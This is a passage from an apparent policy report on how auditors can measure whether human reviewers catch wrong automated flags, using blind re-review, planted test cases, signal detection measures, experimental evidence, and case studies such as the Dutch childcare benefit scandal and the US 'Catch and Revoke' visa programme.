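In blind re-review, a second reviewer examines a sample of flags the agency has already ruled on, without knowing what the first reviewer decided. Suppose officers handled 2,000 flags, upholding 1,900 and rejecting 100. The auditor has a second team re-examine a random 190 of the upheld flags and all 100 of the rejected ones, shuffled together. The team concludes that 38 of the 190 upheld flags were wrong, which suggests about 380 among all 1,900. It agrees that 80 of the rejected flags were wrong.

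catch rate = 80 / (80 + 380) ≈ 17%

Given the sample size, the true share of wrong flags that officers catch probably lies between 14 and 23 per cent. The same exercise shows that 1,540 of the 2,000 flags were correct, a precision of 77 per cent, and that officers upheld nearly 99 per cent of the correct ones. An auditor who re-examined only the rejected flags would have found that officers were right four times out of five, and would have missed the 380 people whose wrong flags were upheld.

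Hiding the first decision matters because a second reviewer may simply follow it. In some firearms cases, the Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory that mainly serves the city's police, masks the first examiner's notes and conclusions, which the second examiner normally sees. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the two examiners initially reached different conclusions in 8 of 40 masked cases, a high rate of disagreement, and settled all eight by discussion. The paper gives no matching figure for ordinary checks, so it can't show how many of those differences would have gone unnoticed without masking.

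The second team also needs better evidence than the first had. Two officers who both look at Ruth's annual tax total will both conclude that she under-reported her income, so their agreement is no evidence that she did. Adding more people doesn't solve this. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells among images of blood. When only 10 per cent of the images showed one, the average student missed 51 per cent of them, and taking a majority vote among several students raised the miss rate, because a vote helps only if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong.

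Where a reliable outside record exists, the auditor can compare upheld decisions with it instead of seeking a second opinion. For example, an employer's payroll file would show which of the agency's income debts were too high. This is the strongest evidence available, but it reveals only the errors that the record covers, and a payroll file won't show that a letter went to an old address.

### Plant wrong flags

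An auditor can also create wrong flags and slip them into the queue. Because the auditor knows these flags are wrong, the catch rate is the share of them that reviewers reject. If reviewers reject 30 out of 100, the rate is 30 per cent, give or take nine points. The British regulator's audit toolkit, ICO's *Human review*, lists a similar option, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information.

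The test works best when reviewers don't recognise it. Crime laboratories have long given analysts announced proficiency tests. *Blind testing in firearms* warns that these may inflate accuracy because people behave differently when they know they are being tested. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 comparison in which laboratories made more errors of both kinds on disguised samples than on announced ones.

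Houston's laboratory shows that test cases can be disguised, though doing so takes care. Between 2015 and 2018, a quality team separate from the analysts submitted 973 invented cases, with false names and real police case numbers. Analysts completed 901 in that period and spotted 51 as tests. They recognised some because the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer, so the team began writing with the wrong hand. One examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own collection. The laboratory also offered a coffee-shop gift card to anyone who identified a test, with a one-dollar penalty for a wrong guess. An agency reviewing database matches would need believable addresses, payment histories and employers, and a way to withdraw each planted case before a letter went out or a debt reached a real person's account.

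The laboratory judged all 901 completed cases satisfactory, which is a strong result, but any such result depends on how hard the planted cases are. A wrong flag with a mismatched date of birth is much easier to catch than one like Ruth's. The planted set should include each kind of error that the system is known to make, and the auditor should report a separate catch rate for each. It should also include cases with missing information. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which doctors checked AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, whether the draft stated something false or left something out.

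To show whether planted errors are too easy to catch, Ghanem proposes dividing reviewers' miss rate on the system's own errors by their miss rate on planted ones. In the re-review example above, officers upheld about 83 per cent of the real wrong flags. If they upheld only 30 per cent of the planted ones, the ratio would be about 2.8, and the planted test would greatly overstate how often officers catch wrong flags. He also recommends changing the test cases regularly and keeping them confidential.

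The number of planted flags can also distort the result. People tend to miss things they rarely encounter, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In a field experiment by Epping and colleagues, 290 users of a medical labelling app looked for cancerous cells in a stream of images. One in five of the ordinary images showed a cancerous cell. The app mixed in test images and revealed the right answer after each one. When half of the test images showed cancerous cells, instead of one in five, users missed fewer cancerous cells in the ordinary images and raised more false alarms.

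Something similar could happen in a benefits office. If 3 per cent of 2,000 flags are wrong, the queue contains 60 wrong flags. Adding 100 planted wrong flags, in line with Houston's target of 5 per cent of casework, raises the share to nearly 8 per cent. Reviewers might then grow more suspicious and catch more wrong flags than they normally would. The experiment relied on immediate feedback, so an auditor can reduce this risk by planting fewer flags over a longer period and withholding the answers until the test ends.

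Occasionally a software fault plants wrong flags by accident. In Allegheny County, a fault fed wrong inputs to the hotline's risk score, so staff sometimes saw a flag that the correct score would not have produced. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores. Staff had opened an investigation in 66 per cent of all calls that carried the top-level flag, and in 57 per cent of those that should not have carried it. By that measure they caught 43 per cent of the wrong flags, even though each rejection required a supervisor's approval. Staff had information that the faulty score lacked, because they had heard the call and could look up the family's records themselves.

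In that study, "wrong" means only that the software should have shown a lower score, a narrower meaning than elsewhere in this section. Some of those children may have needed an investigation anyway. Staff still treated the two groups differently without knowing that the fault existed, which is hard to explain unless they were using some judgement of their own.

### Separate good judgement from readiness to reject

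A reviewer can achieve a perfect catch rate by rejecting every flag, so the auditor also needs to know the share of correct flags that reviewers reject. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish a signal from noise, provides a way to interpret the two figures together.

Imagine that each file leaves the reviewer with an impression of how doubtful the flag is. Wrong flags usually look more doubtful than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the groups, or how well the reviewer can tell them apart. The decision threshold is how doubtful a file has to look before she rejects it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives the standard formulas. With H for the catch rate and F for the share of correct flags rejected, they are

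sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A sensitivity of zero means the reviewer is guessing. A higher threshold means she needs more convincing before rejecting a flag.

| Officer | Wrong flags rejected | Correct flags rejected | Sensitivity | Threshold |
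|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% | 7% | 1.48 | 0.74 |
| Ben | 77% | 23% | 1.48 | 0 |
| Carla | 77% | 7% | 2.21 | 0.37 |

Ben catches far more wrong flags than Anna because he rejects flags more readily, not because he is better at recognising wrong ones. Anna could match him if her manager told her to give claimants the benefit of the doubt, or reduced the paperwork for a rejection. To match Carla, she would need better evidence, more time or more skill. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to AI systems that check other AI systems, similarly argues that a checker's overall accuracy can change because it has become better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones or because it has become more suspicious, and that the two call for different remedies.

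Reporting only the catch rate leaves out useful information, as a face-matching experiment shows. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of photographs, including some of different people whom commercial software had wrongly matched. When the software was on a lenient setting, volunteers accepted about 9 per cent of its wrong matches. On the strictest setting tested, the software made fewer wrong matches, but the faces in them looked more alike, and volunteers accepted 21 per cent. Their sensitivity, which measures how well they could tell pairs of the same person from pairs of different people, fell from 1.81 to 1.24.

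The volunteers caught 79 per cent of the hardest errors but also rejected a third of the correct matches. Edakoth and colleagues acknowledge that their design may have encouraged these rejections, because nine of the twelve pairs each volunteer saw showed two different people. They also hid the software's verdict, which a working reviewer would often see.

The best threshold depends on precision and on the cost of each mistake. In the formula that *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives, put here in terms of flags, a reviewer should reject one when the evidence is more than β times as likely to arise from a wrong flag as from a correct one, where

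β = p / (1 − p) × (cost of rejecting a correct flag / cost of upholding a wrong one)

If the two mistakes are equally bad and precision is 0.60, β is 1.5, so fairly modest evidence is enough to justify rejecting a flag. At a precision of 0.97, β is about 32. A reviewer working with software that precise is right to demand stronger evidence, and will catch a smaller share of the wrong flags as a result. But if wrongly stopping someone's income is ten times as bad as letting an overpayment continue, β falls to about 3. Someone has to decide how much worse one mistake is than the other, and in most agencies it is probably the reviewing officer, who does so without realising it.

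A single officer may review too few planted flags for these formulas to work. If she catches all ten, for example, z is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of catches and 1 to the total, which turns 10 out of 10 into 10.5 out of 11, or 95 per cent. Pooling results across a team gives steadier figures but can hide an officer who approves everything.

### What review times and appeals can add

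Case systems record how long each file was open, and these times are often the first data that journalists and courts obtain. Very short times can rule out a proper review. For example, if an officer has to request payslips from an employer to check a flag, she cannot have checked it if the agency upheld it 40 seconds after she opened it. The auditor should estimate how long the necessary steps take and compare that with the logged times. Ghanem suggests a similar comparison for the whole queue, between the median review time and the time available for a decision.

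Beyond that, times are weak evidence. Most of the volunteers in the face-matching experiment finished all twelve pairs within ten minutes and still caught most of the errors, because everything they needed was on the screen. A file may stay open for half an hour because an officer is studying it or because she has left her desk. Records of which documents she opened are more useful than the total time, and so is her stated reason for the decision, provided that it refers to something in the file. *Unequal Uncertainty* recommends that logs show why a reviewer agreed with the system as well as why she disagreed. ICO's toolkit likewise recommends that agencies log reviewers' decisions and what they considered, as well as overrides. An auditor who has only a log of overrides can't examine how reviewers decided to uphold the other flags.

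The number of successful appeals, which agencies also cite, can understate how many wrong flags reviewers uphold. In the re-review example, officers upheld 380 wrong flags. Suppose that 95 of those people appeal and 60 win. The agency can report that appeals overturned only about 3 per cent of its 1,900 upheld flags, although 20 per cent were wrong. The 285 people who did not appeal may never have received the letter, may have missed the deadline, or may have decided that a small debt wasn't worth the trouble. Some will have paid because they assumed that the government's figures were right. If the agency quietly cancels a debt before the hearing, that may not count as a successful appeal.

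The success rate among people who do appeal tends to overstate how often reviewers uphold wrong flags, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. A 60 per cent success rate therefore doesn't mean that 60 per cent of all upheld flags were wrong. Some appeals also succeed because the agency broke a procedural rule, even though the flag was correct.

Individual appeals are more informative than appeal totals. When someone wins on the facts, the auditor has a wrong flag that a reviewer upheld and the evidence that showed it was wrong. If that evidence, such as payslips, was already in the file, the reviewer overlooked it. If it arrived only with the appeal, the agency had asked the reviewer to judge the case without it.

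## What experiments show about people checking machine advice

Experiments can give an auditor a rough idea of what share of a machine's errors reviewers will catch, before the auditor opens an agency's files. The studies that allow a count suggest that people who see the machine's answer and could find evidence against it reject between a quarter and a half of its wrong outputs. People who have only the information that the machine used still override it often, but they are no more likely to do so when it is wrong than when it is right. None of these studies took place in a benefits office or an immigration agency, and several used students or invented cases, so the figures are only a starting point for an audit.

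### People who overrode the wrong recommendations

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people, just over half of them students at a technical university in Zurich, to predict how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. Each participant saw 20 profiles listing nine facts about a student, such as favourite subject and family socio-economic status. Each profile came with a recommended rank from either a statistical model or another person, and the researchers made sure that the two sources gave almost identical advice. They randomly assigned participants to two groups: 108 had to accept the recommendation and 184 could change it. Participants earned more money for accurate predictions, but did not learn during the experiment how well they were doing.

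People who could change a recommendation did so 63 per cent of the time. Their changes made the predictions slightly worse. They missed the student's true rank by an average of 18.0 percentile points, compared with 17.4 for people who could not change the recommendation.

More worryingly, participants changed only 60 per cent of the worst recommendations, which were at least 26 points off, compared with 64 per cent of the better ones. Their changes to the worst recommendations were also smaller, at 9.6 points against 11.3. An agency that relies on reviewers to stop the most serious errors would have done better here if they had intervened at random.

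The likely explanation is that participants saw exactly the same information the model used. The model makes a large error when a student does much better or worse than the profile suggests. Someone who reads the same profile will probably be misled in the same way and find the recommendation reasonable. An officer who sees only Ruth's annual tax total is in a similar position.

The experiment took place in autumn 2021, in conditions very different from enforcement. The participants were mostly young and had no training in the task, and a mistake cost them a few francs. Sele and Chugunova mention that experts might make better changes, but that they also tend to rely less on good advice, which could make their decisions less accurate.

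### Professionals overseeing a discriminatory system

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes a larger experiment that the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, ran in the summer of 2023. The 1,411 participants worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan.

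The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay. Machine-learning software predicted how well they had done. One version took gender and nationality into account and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version ignored both characteristics. The researchers told participants which version they had, and warned those with the first version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. A third group worked without software.

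Even when the software graded one applicant well above the other, participants picked the favoured applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They followed the discriminatory version of the software as readily as the fair one. The advice still affected who they chose. Without software, participants tended to favour women over comparable men. This preference disappeared when they used the fair version and became a bias against women when they used the discriminatory one.

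Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, meaning a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and contrast it with automation bias. Participants overrode the software often, but this was not effective oversight, because they rejected discriminatory advice no more often than fair advice. A log showing that staff rejected the software's choice nearly half the time could therefore mislead an auditor into seeing independent judgement.

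If a reviewer's rejections are unrelated to whether a flag is wrong, she rejects the same share of wrong flags as of all flags. An office that upholds 95 per cent of its flags in this way catches 5 per cent of the wrong ones. In the Commission's experiment, people followed the two versions at equal rates. This suggests that their rejections were unrelated to errors but doesn't prove it, because the experiment can't establish that any particular recommendation was wrong.

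The pay scheme may also have discouraged participants from resisting the software. They earned more if the person they picked performed well, and most would have earned more by always following the software, whichever version they had. They earned nothing extra for refusing to discriminate. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the software. A benefits officer has a legal test to apply, which should help, but her agency may also count recovered debts as success.

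### Reviewers who follow advice they already agree with

People may override advice because it conflicts with what they already think, rather than because it is wrong. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested this in *‘Just like I thought’*, a 2023 study of 124 Dutch street-level police officers. In an online survey, the officers read about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. A mock AI system predicted the offender's escape route, and the officers chose between two locations to help seal off the area. The researchers varied whether the recommendation agreed with the officers' professional intuition and whether it came with an explanation.

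Across 294 decisions, the officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own judgement. Explanations made no difference to their trust. So an experienced officer reviewing flags may well reject a wrong flag that conflicts with what she knows about the job, but she will accept a wrong one that fits her expectations and may reject a correct one that surprises her.

The participants were real officers doing something close to their normal work, which makes this study more relevant to enforcement than the Zurich one. It was still a survey, so a wrong answer could not let a suspect get away or put an innocent person through a roadblock. The officers were also deciding where to go, which is less serious than deciding whether to punish somebody.

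Selten and colleagues built on earlier experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc in the Netherlands, which also found no general tendency to defer to algorithms. Participants judged teachers' performance using a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. They followed the prediction no more closely when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. In one of the studies, people were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, but the source of the prediction again made no significant difference.

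Albright's study of bail in Kentucky offers some support for this from real courts. It found that judges overrode a recommended default to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. If benefits officers behave the same way, they will leave wrong flags in place more often for people they already distrust. An overall catch rate would hide this difference, so an auditor with enough cases should calculate the rate separately for each group.

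### What the child-welfare screeners had

The best evidence on reviewers doing their actual jobs comes from the faulty risk score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied 11,802 calls from 2015 to 2017 that the law did not require hotline staff to investigate. Staff rejected 43 per cent of the top-level flags that the fault had produced.

That catch rate looks less impressive given that the screeners dismissed 34 per cent of all calls with a top-level flag. If they rejected correctly calculated flags at the same rate, their sensitivity was about 0.24, far below the 1.24 that volunteers achieved on the hardest face matches. The true figure is a little higher, because the 34 per cent includes the miscalculated calls. This measure may also be unfair to the screeners, because the score was only one factor in their decision and a high-scoring call could have an innocent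 explanation.

Screeners did much better when the fault made a score too low. Among calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15 out of 20, they sent almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher for investigation, and around 30 per cent of the others. They seem to have been right, since more than half of the underscored calls they sent for investigation led to services for the family, compared with 15 per cent of the rest. Scores that were too high showed no such clear pattern outside the top range.

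This asymmetry matters for enforcement, where a wrong flag corresponds to a score that is too high. The fault itself may partly explain the asymmetry. It often replaced entries in a family's history with zeros, so a screener who opened the records could see history that was left out of the score. A score that is too high is probably harder to notice, because the screener has to judge that the file contains too little to support it.

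Unlike the participants in Zurich, the screeners could draw on the call itself and on the family's records, which still held the correct information, and they had time to read them. They had also learned the job before the software arrived and knew how to read the raw records. De-Arteaga and colleagues emphasize these conditions most, but they could not vary them, so they can't say which one mattered most. They also ask whether staff hired after the tool's introduction would do as well, a question that also matters for agencies whose experienced officers are retiring.

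Before the tool was introduced, screeners investigated 58 per cent of the calls that would have earned a top-level flag. Afterwards they investigated 71 per cent, which suggests that they did not ignore the software. They also seem to have corrected it to some extent. In a later study of the same hotline, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reported that the gap between investigation rates for Black and white children would have been 20 per cent under the algorithm alone, and that the workers' decisions narrowed it to 9 per cent.

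### Newer evidence from working institutions

Researchers can rarely randomise what working officials see, because it would mean knowingly giving some people a worse score. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, avoided this problem at a selective American university by building two models that predicted admission with similar accuracy. They scored 19,545 applications from 1 to 10 with both models, which gave different scores for 73 per cent of them. During the 2022 cycle, admissions officers saw one of the two scores for each application, chosen at random.

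When the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised an applicant's chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The officers also had essays, recommendation letters and background information, and the university presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention.

However, only about 4 per cent of the applicants in question got in, and the margin of error was roughly one percentage point, so the higher score could have increased admissions by as much as a quarter without the experiment detecting it. The two scores were also often only one or two steps apart. The study does rule out officers mechanically following the score, but officers who never looked at it would have produced the same result. Nor can the study provide a catch rate, because there is no correct answer to whether an applicant deserved a place.

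Most of the other field studies that Lee and colleagues review had similar results. In a randomised trial of academic advising at Georgia State University, Schechtman and colleagues estimated in 2025 that advisers had plausibly used information from outside the algorithm to choose about two-thirds of their interventions. In another randomised trial, giving judges a pretrial risk score had little overall effect on their decisions. Virginia's sentencing tool had more influence. Judges there gave longer sentences to people with higher scores, but were still lenient towards young defendants whom the tool rated as dangerous.

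The newer work therefore supports the Allegheny finding that professionals with a full file don't simply follow a score, but it doesn't show that they can tell which scores are wrong. An admissions office or a courtroom also has a culture of individual judgement, which may be missing from an agency that processes thousands of debt letters a week.

### Do people defer by nature, or for lack of evidence?

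Giving reviewers better files will not help much if Green is right that people can't reliably oversee algorithms, but payroll records or a phone call could make a large difference if reviewers fail mainly because they have nothing to check the machine against.

Much of the evidence shows people overriding the machine rather than deferring to it. The Zurich participants changed most of the recommendations they received, the human resources and banking staff rejected nearly half, and the Dutch police officers followed their own judgement. They went wrong in choosing which outputs to reject. Telling them to trust the machine less would only make them quicker to reject flags, including correct ones.

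Lack of evidence accounts well for what happened in Zurich, and it fits the case of the Australian officers who averaged incomes by hand when claimants did not reply. But it can't be the whole explanation, because people also follow wrong advice when they have evidence against it. The students in Skitka's flight simulator rejected only about 35 per cent of the computer's wrong instructions, and the Allegheny screeners upheld more than half of the wrong flags even though they had the family's records. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) also found, in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, that incorrect advice from a supposed AI system affected how people judged defendants in two simulated experiments.

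Seeing the machine's answer may be part of the reason people miss its errors. The volunteers who compared photographs of faces did not know the software's answer, and they caught far more errors than people who did.

| Who checked | Evidence against the machine | Saw the machine's answer? | Wrong outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in Skitka's flight simulator | Gauges and map on the same screen | Yes | 35% |
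| Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County | The call and the family's records | Yes | 43% |
| Volunteers comparing faces | Both photographs | No | 79% on the hardest setting |

These rows come from very different tasks, and the volunteers in the face-matching task also rejected a third of the correct matches, so the table can't show how much of the gap comes from hiding the answer. It is good evidence that people can catch some of a machine's errors, but it gives no reason to assume they will catch most of them once they have a complete file.

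The type of task matters too. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that research on over-reliance has mostly studied tasks with an answer that someone could in principle find out, such as diagnosing a patient or spotting a fault in a cockpit. Research on people who ignore algorithms has mostly studied predictions about human behaviour, such as whether a defendant will turn up in court. Most experiments in which people freely overrode the machine are of this second kind. Checking Ruth's flag is a task of the first kind, because payslips could settle whether it is right. But an officer may find an apparent mismatch between two official records more convincing than a risk score, and stop checking there.

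None of the studies described here ran the direct test, which would give officers the same flags and let a random half of the officers see payroll records. The existing evidence suggests that independent information is necessary for catching errors like Ruth's, but it is not sufficient. An auditor who finds that reviewers have no such information should expect them to catch wrong flags at about the same rate as the agency rejects flags overall. If reviewers do have it, the results from the flight simulator and Allegheny County suggest they would catch roughly 35 to 45 per cent, though this estimate is very uncertain. An agency that says its reviewers catch 90 per cent of wrong flags might be right, particularly if the errors are easy to see, but it should have results from planted cases to prove it.

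### When a language model writes the summary

Most participants in these experiments received a number, a grade or a short recommendation. A language model can also summarize the whole case, and a busy reviewer may read the summary instead of the documents. De-Arteaga and colleagues raised a version of this problem before such models were common. The Allegheny tool showed staff a score but none of the data behind it. Seeing the data might have helped them notice the fault, or it might have led them to trust the tool's version and stop opening the original records.

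Experiments on language models give some grounds for concern. In one, doctors who checked AI-drafted messages to patients missed most of the planted errors. In another, Wilson and colleagues reported in 2025 that biased recommendations from language models altered people's hiring decisions. Lee and colleagues cite that study when they warn that their own result may not hold elsewhere. Neither the medical nor the hiring experiment was about enforcement, and newer models may make fewer mistakes than those tested.

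Reviewers would still face this difficulty if the model made fewer mistakes. Suppose a model summarises Ruth's file accurately but leaves out a note saying that she works at the hotel only in summer. The officer would have a well-written account of a $13,000 discrepancy and no reason to doubt it. The officer would be in much the same position as the participants in Zurich, even though the file contained the evidence that could clear Ruth.

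## Flags reviewed by officials at a desk

When an agency promises that a human checks every case, it usually means that an official at a desk examines each flag before anything happens to the person. The five programmes below were meant to work this way. Published counts for traffic cameras in Queensland and air passenger screening in the European Union show that reviewers reject most of the flags they receive. The Dutch childcare benefit checks, a British tool for immigration cases and the US State Department's "Catch and Revoke" programme have no public rejection rate. For those three, documents and testimony describe working conditions that give little reason to assume reviewers stopped many wrong flags.

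| Programme | Number flagged | What the reviewer had | Number rejected | Main unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefit | No clear total | The application, without reasons for its score | Unknown | How many of the harmed parents the model had flagged |
| British immigration tool (IPIC) | Unknown | A recommendation and Home Office records | Unknown | How often officials reject a recommendation |
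| Catch and Revoke | More than 5,000 names from one website; AI flags unknown | A dossier and a covering letter | None of the five documented cases | What AI contributed, and how many cases officials refused |
| Queensland cameras, 2024 | 2.7 million | The photograph | About 2.59 million | How many fines were wrong |
| EU air passengers, 2019 | 0.59% of passengers | Booking data and the matching record or rule | About four in five | How many of the remaining matches were wrong |

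### A score without reasons

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and checks later whether the parents qualified. From 2013 it used a risk classification model, trained on past cases, to score applications. Staff manually reviewed those with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the Dutch privacy regulator concluded in 2020 that using this input was unlawful and discriminatory.

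Staff received no information about why an application had scored highly, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). An official knew that the system had flagged a file, but not whether the reason was the family's income, the hours of childcare or the applicant's nationality. She therefore couldn't judge whether the reason made sense, or notice that nationality affected which files she reviewed.

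Hiding a machine's answer can help a reviewer, and may have helped the volunteers who compared faces. But the Dutch officials knew the answer, since a file reached them because of its high score. They lacked only the machine's reasons, which they might have been able to check.

The officials could ask parents for independent evidence, such as contracts, invoices and proof of payment. But until October 2019, the tax authority and the country's highest administrative court read the law as requiring parents who could not account for all their childcare costs to repay the entire benefit. A mother who received €9,000 and could not prove that she had paid the last €300 of her own share would owe the full €9,000. An official who searched a file for faults would often find one, and a small fault was enough to confirm the flag. More careful reading could therefore have produced more unjustified debts.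 In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry called the outcome an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

The scandal harmed tens of thousands of parents, but many of them came under suspicion in ways that didn't involve the model, especially through investigations of whole childminding agencies. In one case, which the Dutch National Ombudsman examined in 2017, officials had stopped payments to 232 families because of suspicions about a single agency. An auditor would need to separate these parents from those the model flagged before blaming either the model or the people who reviewed its output.

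### One click to accept, a written explanation to reject

The British Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool uses immigration records to recommend which cases caseworkers should act on and what they should do next, such as arranging the person's return. The campaign group Privacy International obtained the tool's training manuals after a long freedom of information dispute, and the Guardian described them in November 2024.

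According to the manuals, an official who agreed with a recommendation clicked a button marked "accept" and confirmed that other Home Office systems were up to date. An official who disagreed had to tick boxes giving the reasons and write an explanation. Privacy International feared that officials would rubber-stamp the tool's output because accepting a recommendation was so much easier than rejecting it.

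The Home Office answered that IPIC follows fixed rules, does not learn from data, and leaves a human responsible for each decision. Asking officials to explain why they reject a recommendation is also sensible, because their explanations can reveal a faulty rule and discourage them from making exceptions only for people they like. But explanations of acceptances would be just as useful, because an official who had to name the document that supported a recommendation would at least have to open it.

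The manuals describe how the software works, not how people use it. Conscientious caseworkers may reject many recommendations even though doing so takes extra typing. About 41,000 people were facing removal action when the Guardian's report appeared, but that is the caseload, not the number of recommendations. The Home Office could settle the question by publishing how many recommendations its officials accept and reject, and how long they spend on each.

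### What was reported about "Catch and Revoke"

In March 2025, unnamed officials described a new programme for cancelling the visas of foreign students who appeared to support Hamas. Axios' *State Dept. to use AI to revoke visas of foreign students* reported that the programme would include AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' social media accounts. One senior official said that a post that looked "pro-Hamas" could be grounds for revoking a visa. The officials gave no error rate for the software and did not explain what a person would check after it flagged a post.

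The government's own instructions were broader. The Congressional Research Service's *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and Revocations* (2026) describes a cable, also called "Catch and Revoke", that told consular officers to use law enforcement systems to monitor visa holders. An officer who caught someone misusing a visa "should generally revoke it".

Sworn evidence came from a lawsuit, *AAUP v. Rubio*, in which the American Association of University Professors and others challenged the arrests of students and academics who had protested about Gaza. *Findings of Fact and Rulings of Law* (Young, 2025), by the federal judge who tried the case, explains how the Department of Homeland Security gathered names. He describes analysts working through lists, and AI plays no part in his account.

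### What officials testified in *AAUP v. Rubio*

Peter Hatch, who ran the intelligence office of Homeland Security Investigations, testified that department leaders told him to review the people listed on Canary Mission. The website profiles more than 5,000 people and groups that it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews. Hatch's office also took names from the website of the group Betar US and from lists that senior officials supplied. To review all the names quickly, it moved analysts from units that worked on terrorism, cybercrime and trade.

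People compiled the list, so the names on it are not automated flags. The testimony is still relevant to how the government reviews such flags, because State Department officials received a name and a set of allegations that someone else had put together, much as they would if software had selected the person.

The testimony doesn't rule out AI elsewhere in the programme, since the State Department may have scanned social media separately. In October 2025, three unions made a broader claim in a lawsuit listed by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, a database of US immigration policies. They alleged that the government uses AI to monitor what every visa holder posts online.

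Hatch's analysts wrote reports on fewer than 5 per cent of the roughly 5,000 people they looked into. The office normally wrote a report on everyone it reviewed, but in this case it was looking only for non-citizens, and Hatch understood that the volume of names required it to write reports only on people who had taken part in protests. The low percentage therefore doesn't show that analysts were good at recognising unfounded allegations.

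For each report, a second Homeland Security office then decided whether to send the State Department a letter about the person. State Department staff drafted a recommendation, and John Armstrong, the senior consular official, could revoke a visa himself. Only Secretary of State Marco Rubio could declare someone deportable on foreign policy grounds because of lawful speech or associations.

The trial produced detailed records for five people. All the dates are in March 2025.

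| Person | Analysts' report | Letter to State | Decision | What State Department staff wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yunseo Chung | 6 March | 6 March | Deportable, 8 March | Homeland Security had identified no other ground for removal |
| Mahmoud Khalil | 6 March | 7 March | Deportable, 8 March | The same, in a joint memo with Chung |
| Badar Khan Suri | 10 March | 14 March | Deportable, 15 March | Staff had found no further public information about antisemitic conduct |
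| Mohsen Mahdawi | 12 March | 14 March | Deportable, 15 March | No indication of material support for terrorism; a court might see his actions as tied to protected speech |
| Rümeysa Öztürk | 17 March | 21 March | Visa revoked, 21 March | No evidence of antisemitic activity or of public support for terrorism |

Officials upheld all five cases within two days of the letter. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Landmark trial ends with court's ruling to come*, the plaintiffs' lawyers called the speed of the State Department's review "astonishing". More importantly, the department added almost nothing to the dossiers. For Chung, Khalil and Mahdawi, Armstrong relied solely on what Homeland Security had sent him.

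Several of the people involved could also believe that someone else was making the real judgement. Hatch testified that his analysts looked for "indicators" and did not decide whether an activity supported terrorism. Andre Watson signed the letters to the State Department but had not written them. In Khan Suri's case, State Department staff looked for independent information, found none, and deferred to Homeland Security as the investigating agency. Although the case had passed through several offices, its main allegations still rested on the analysts' first report.

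Öztürk's case is the most instructive because a reviewer did notice the problem. She was a doctoral student at Tufts University who had co-written an opinion article urging the university to divest from companies with ties to Israel. Stuart Wilson, a State Department official, compared the allegations with the evidence and wrote that Homeland Security had not provided "any evidence" that she had engaged in antisemitic activity or publicly supported a terrorist organisation, and that its information did not establish any ground of ineligibility. He still recommended revoking her visa, because the law leaves revocation to the official's discretion. Armstrong agreed the same day, and agents arrested her four days later.

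Wilson noticed the missing evidence and said so in his memo, so automation bias cannot explain that outcome. An auditor who read the memo would find the specific, written reasoning that usually indicates real review. But Wilson's finding could not stop the case, so an auditor should check what happens after a reviewer records that evidence is missing.

Armstrong testified that he "thought long and hard" about Öztürk, and Young believed him. But Armstrong had never received guidance on what counts as antisemitism, and he treated her activities and associations as something other than speech, which Young considered a misunderstanding of the law. Armstrong also testified that mistakes in this work could lead to another 9/11. An official who fears that wrongly rejecting a case could lead to such an attack will uphold cases on thin evidence, however long he thinks about them.

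These five cases can't be used to calculate an uphold rate. The plaintiffs obtained records on these people because the government had already acted against them, and someone whose case the State Department refused would probably never have heard about it. Press reports summarised by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project say that there were about 100 dossiers, more than 75 of them on people Canary Mission had listed, and that Homeland Security referred dozens of cases, but they don't say how many the State Department turned down.

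By December 2025 the government had reportedly revoked the visas or ended the student status of more than 8,000 foreign students, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some of those actions followed a search of criminal records, and no public breakdown shows how many began with an AI scan of social media.

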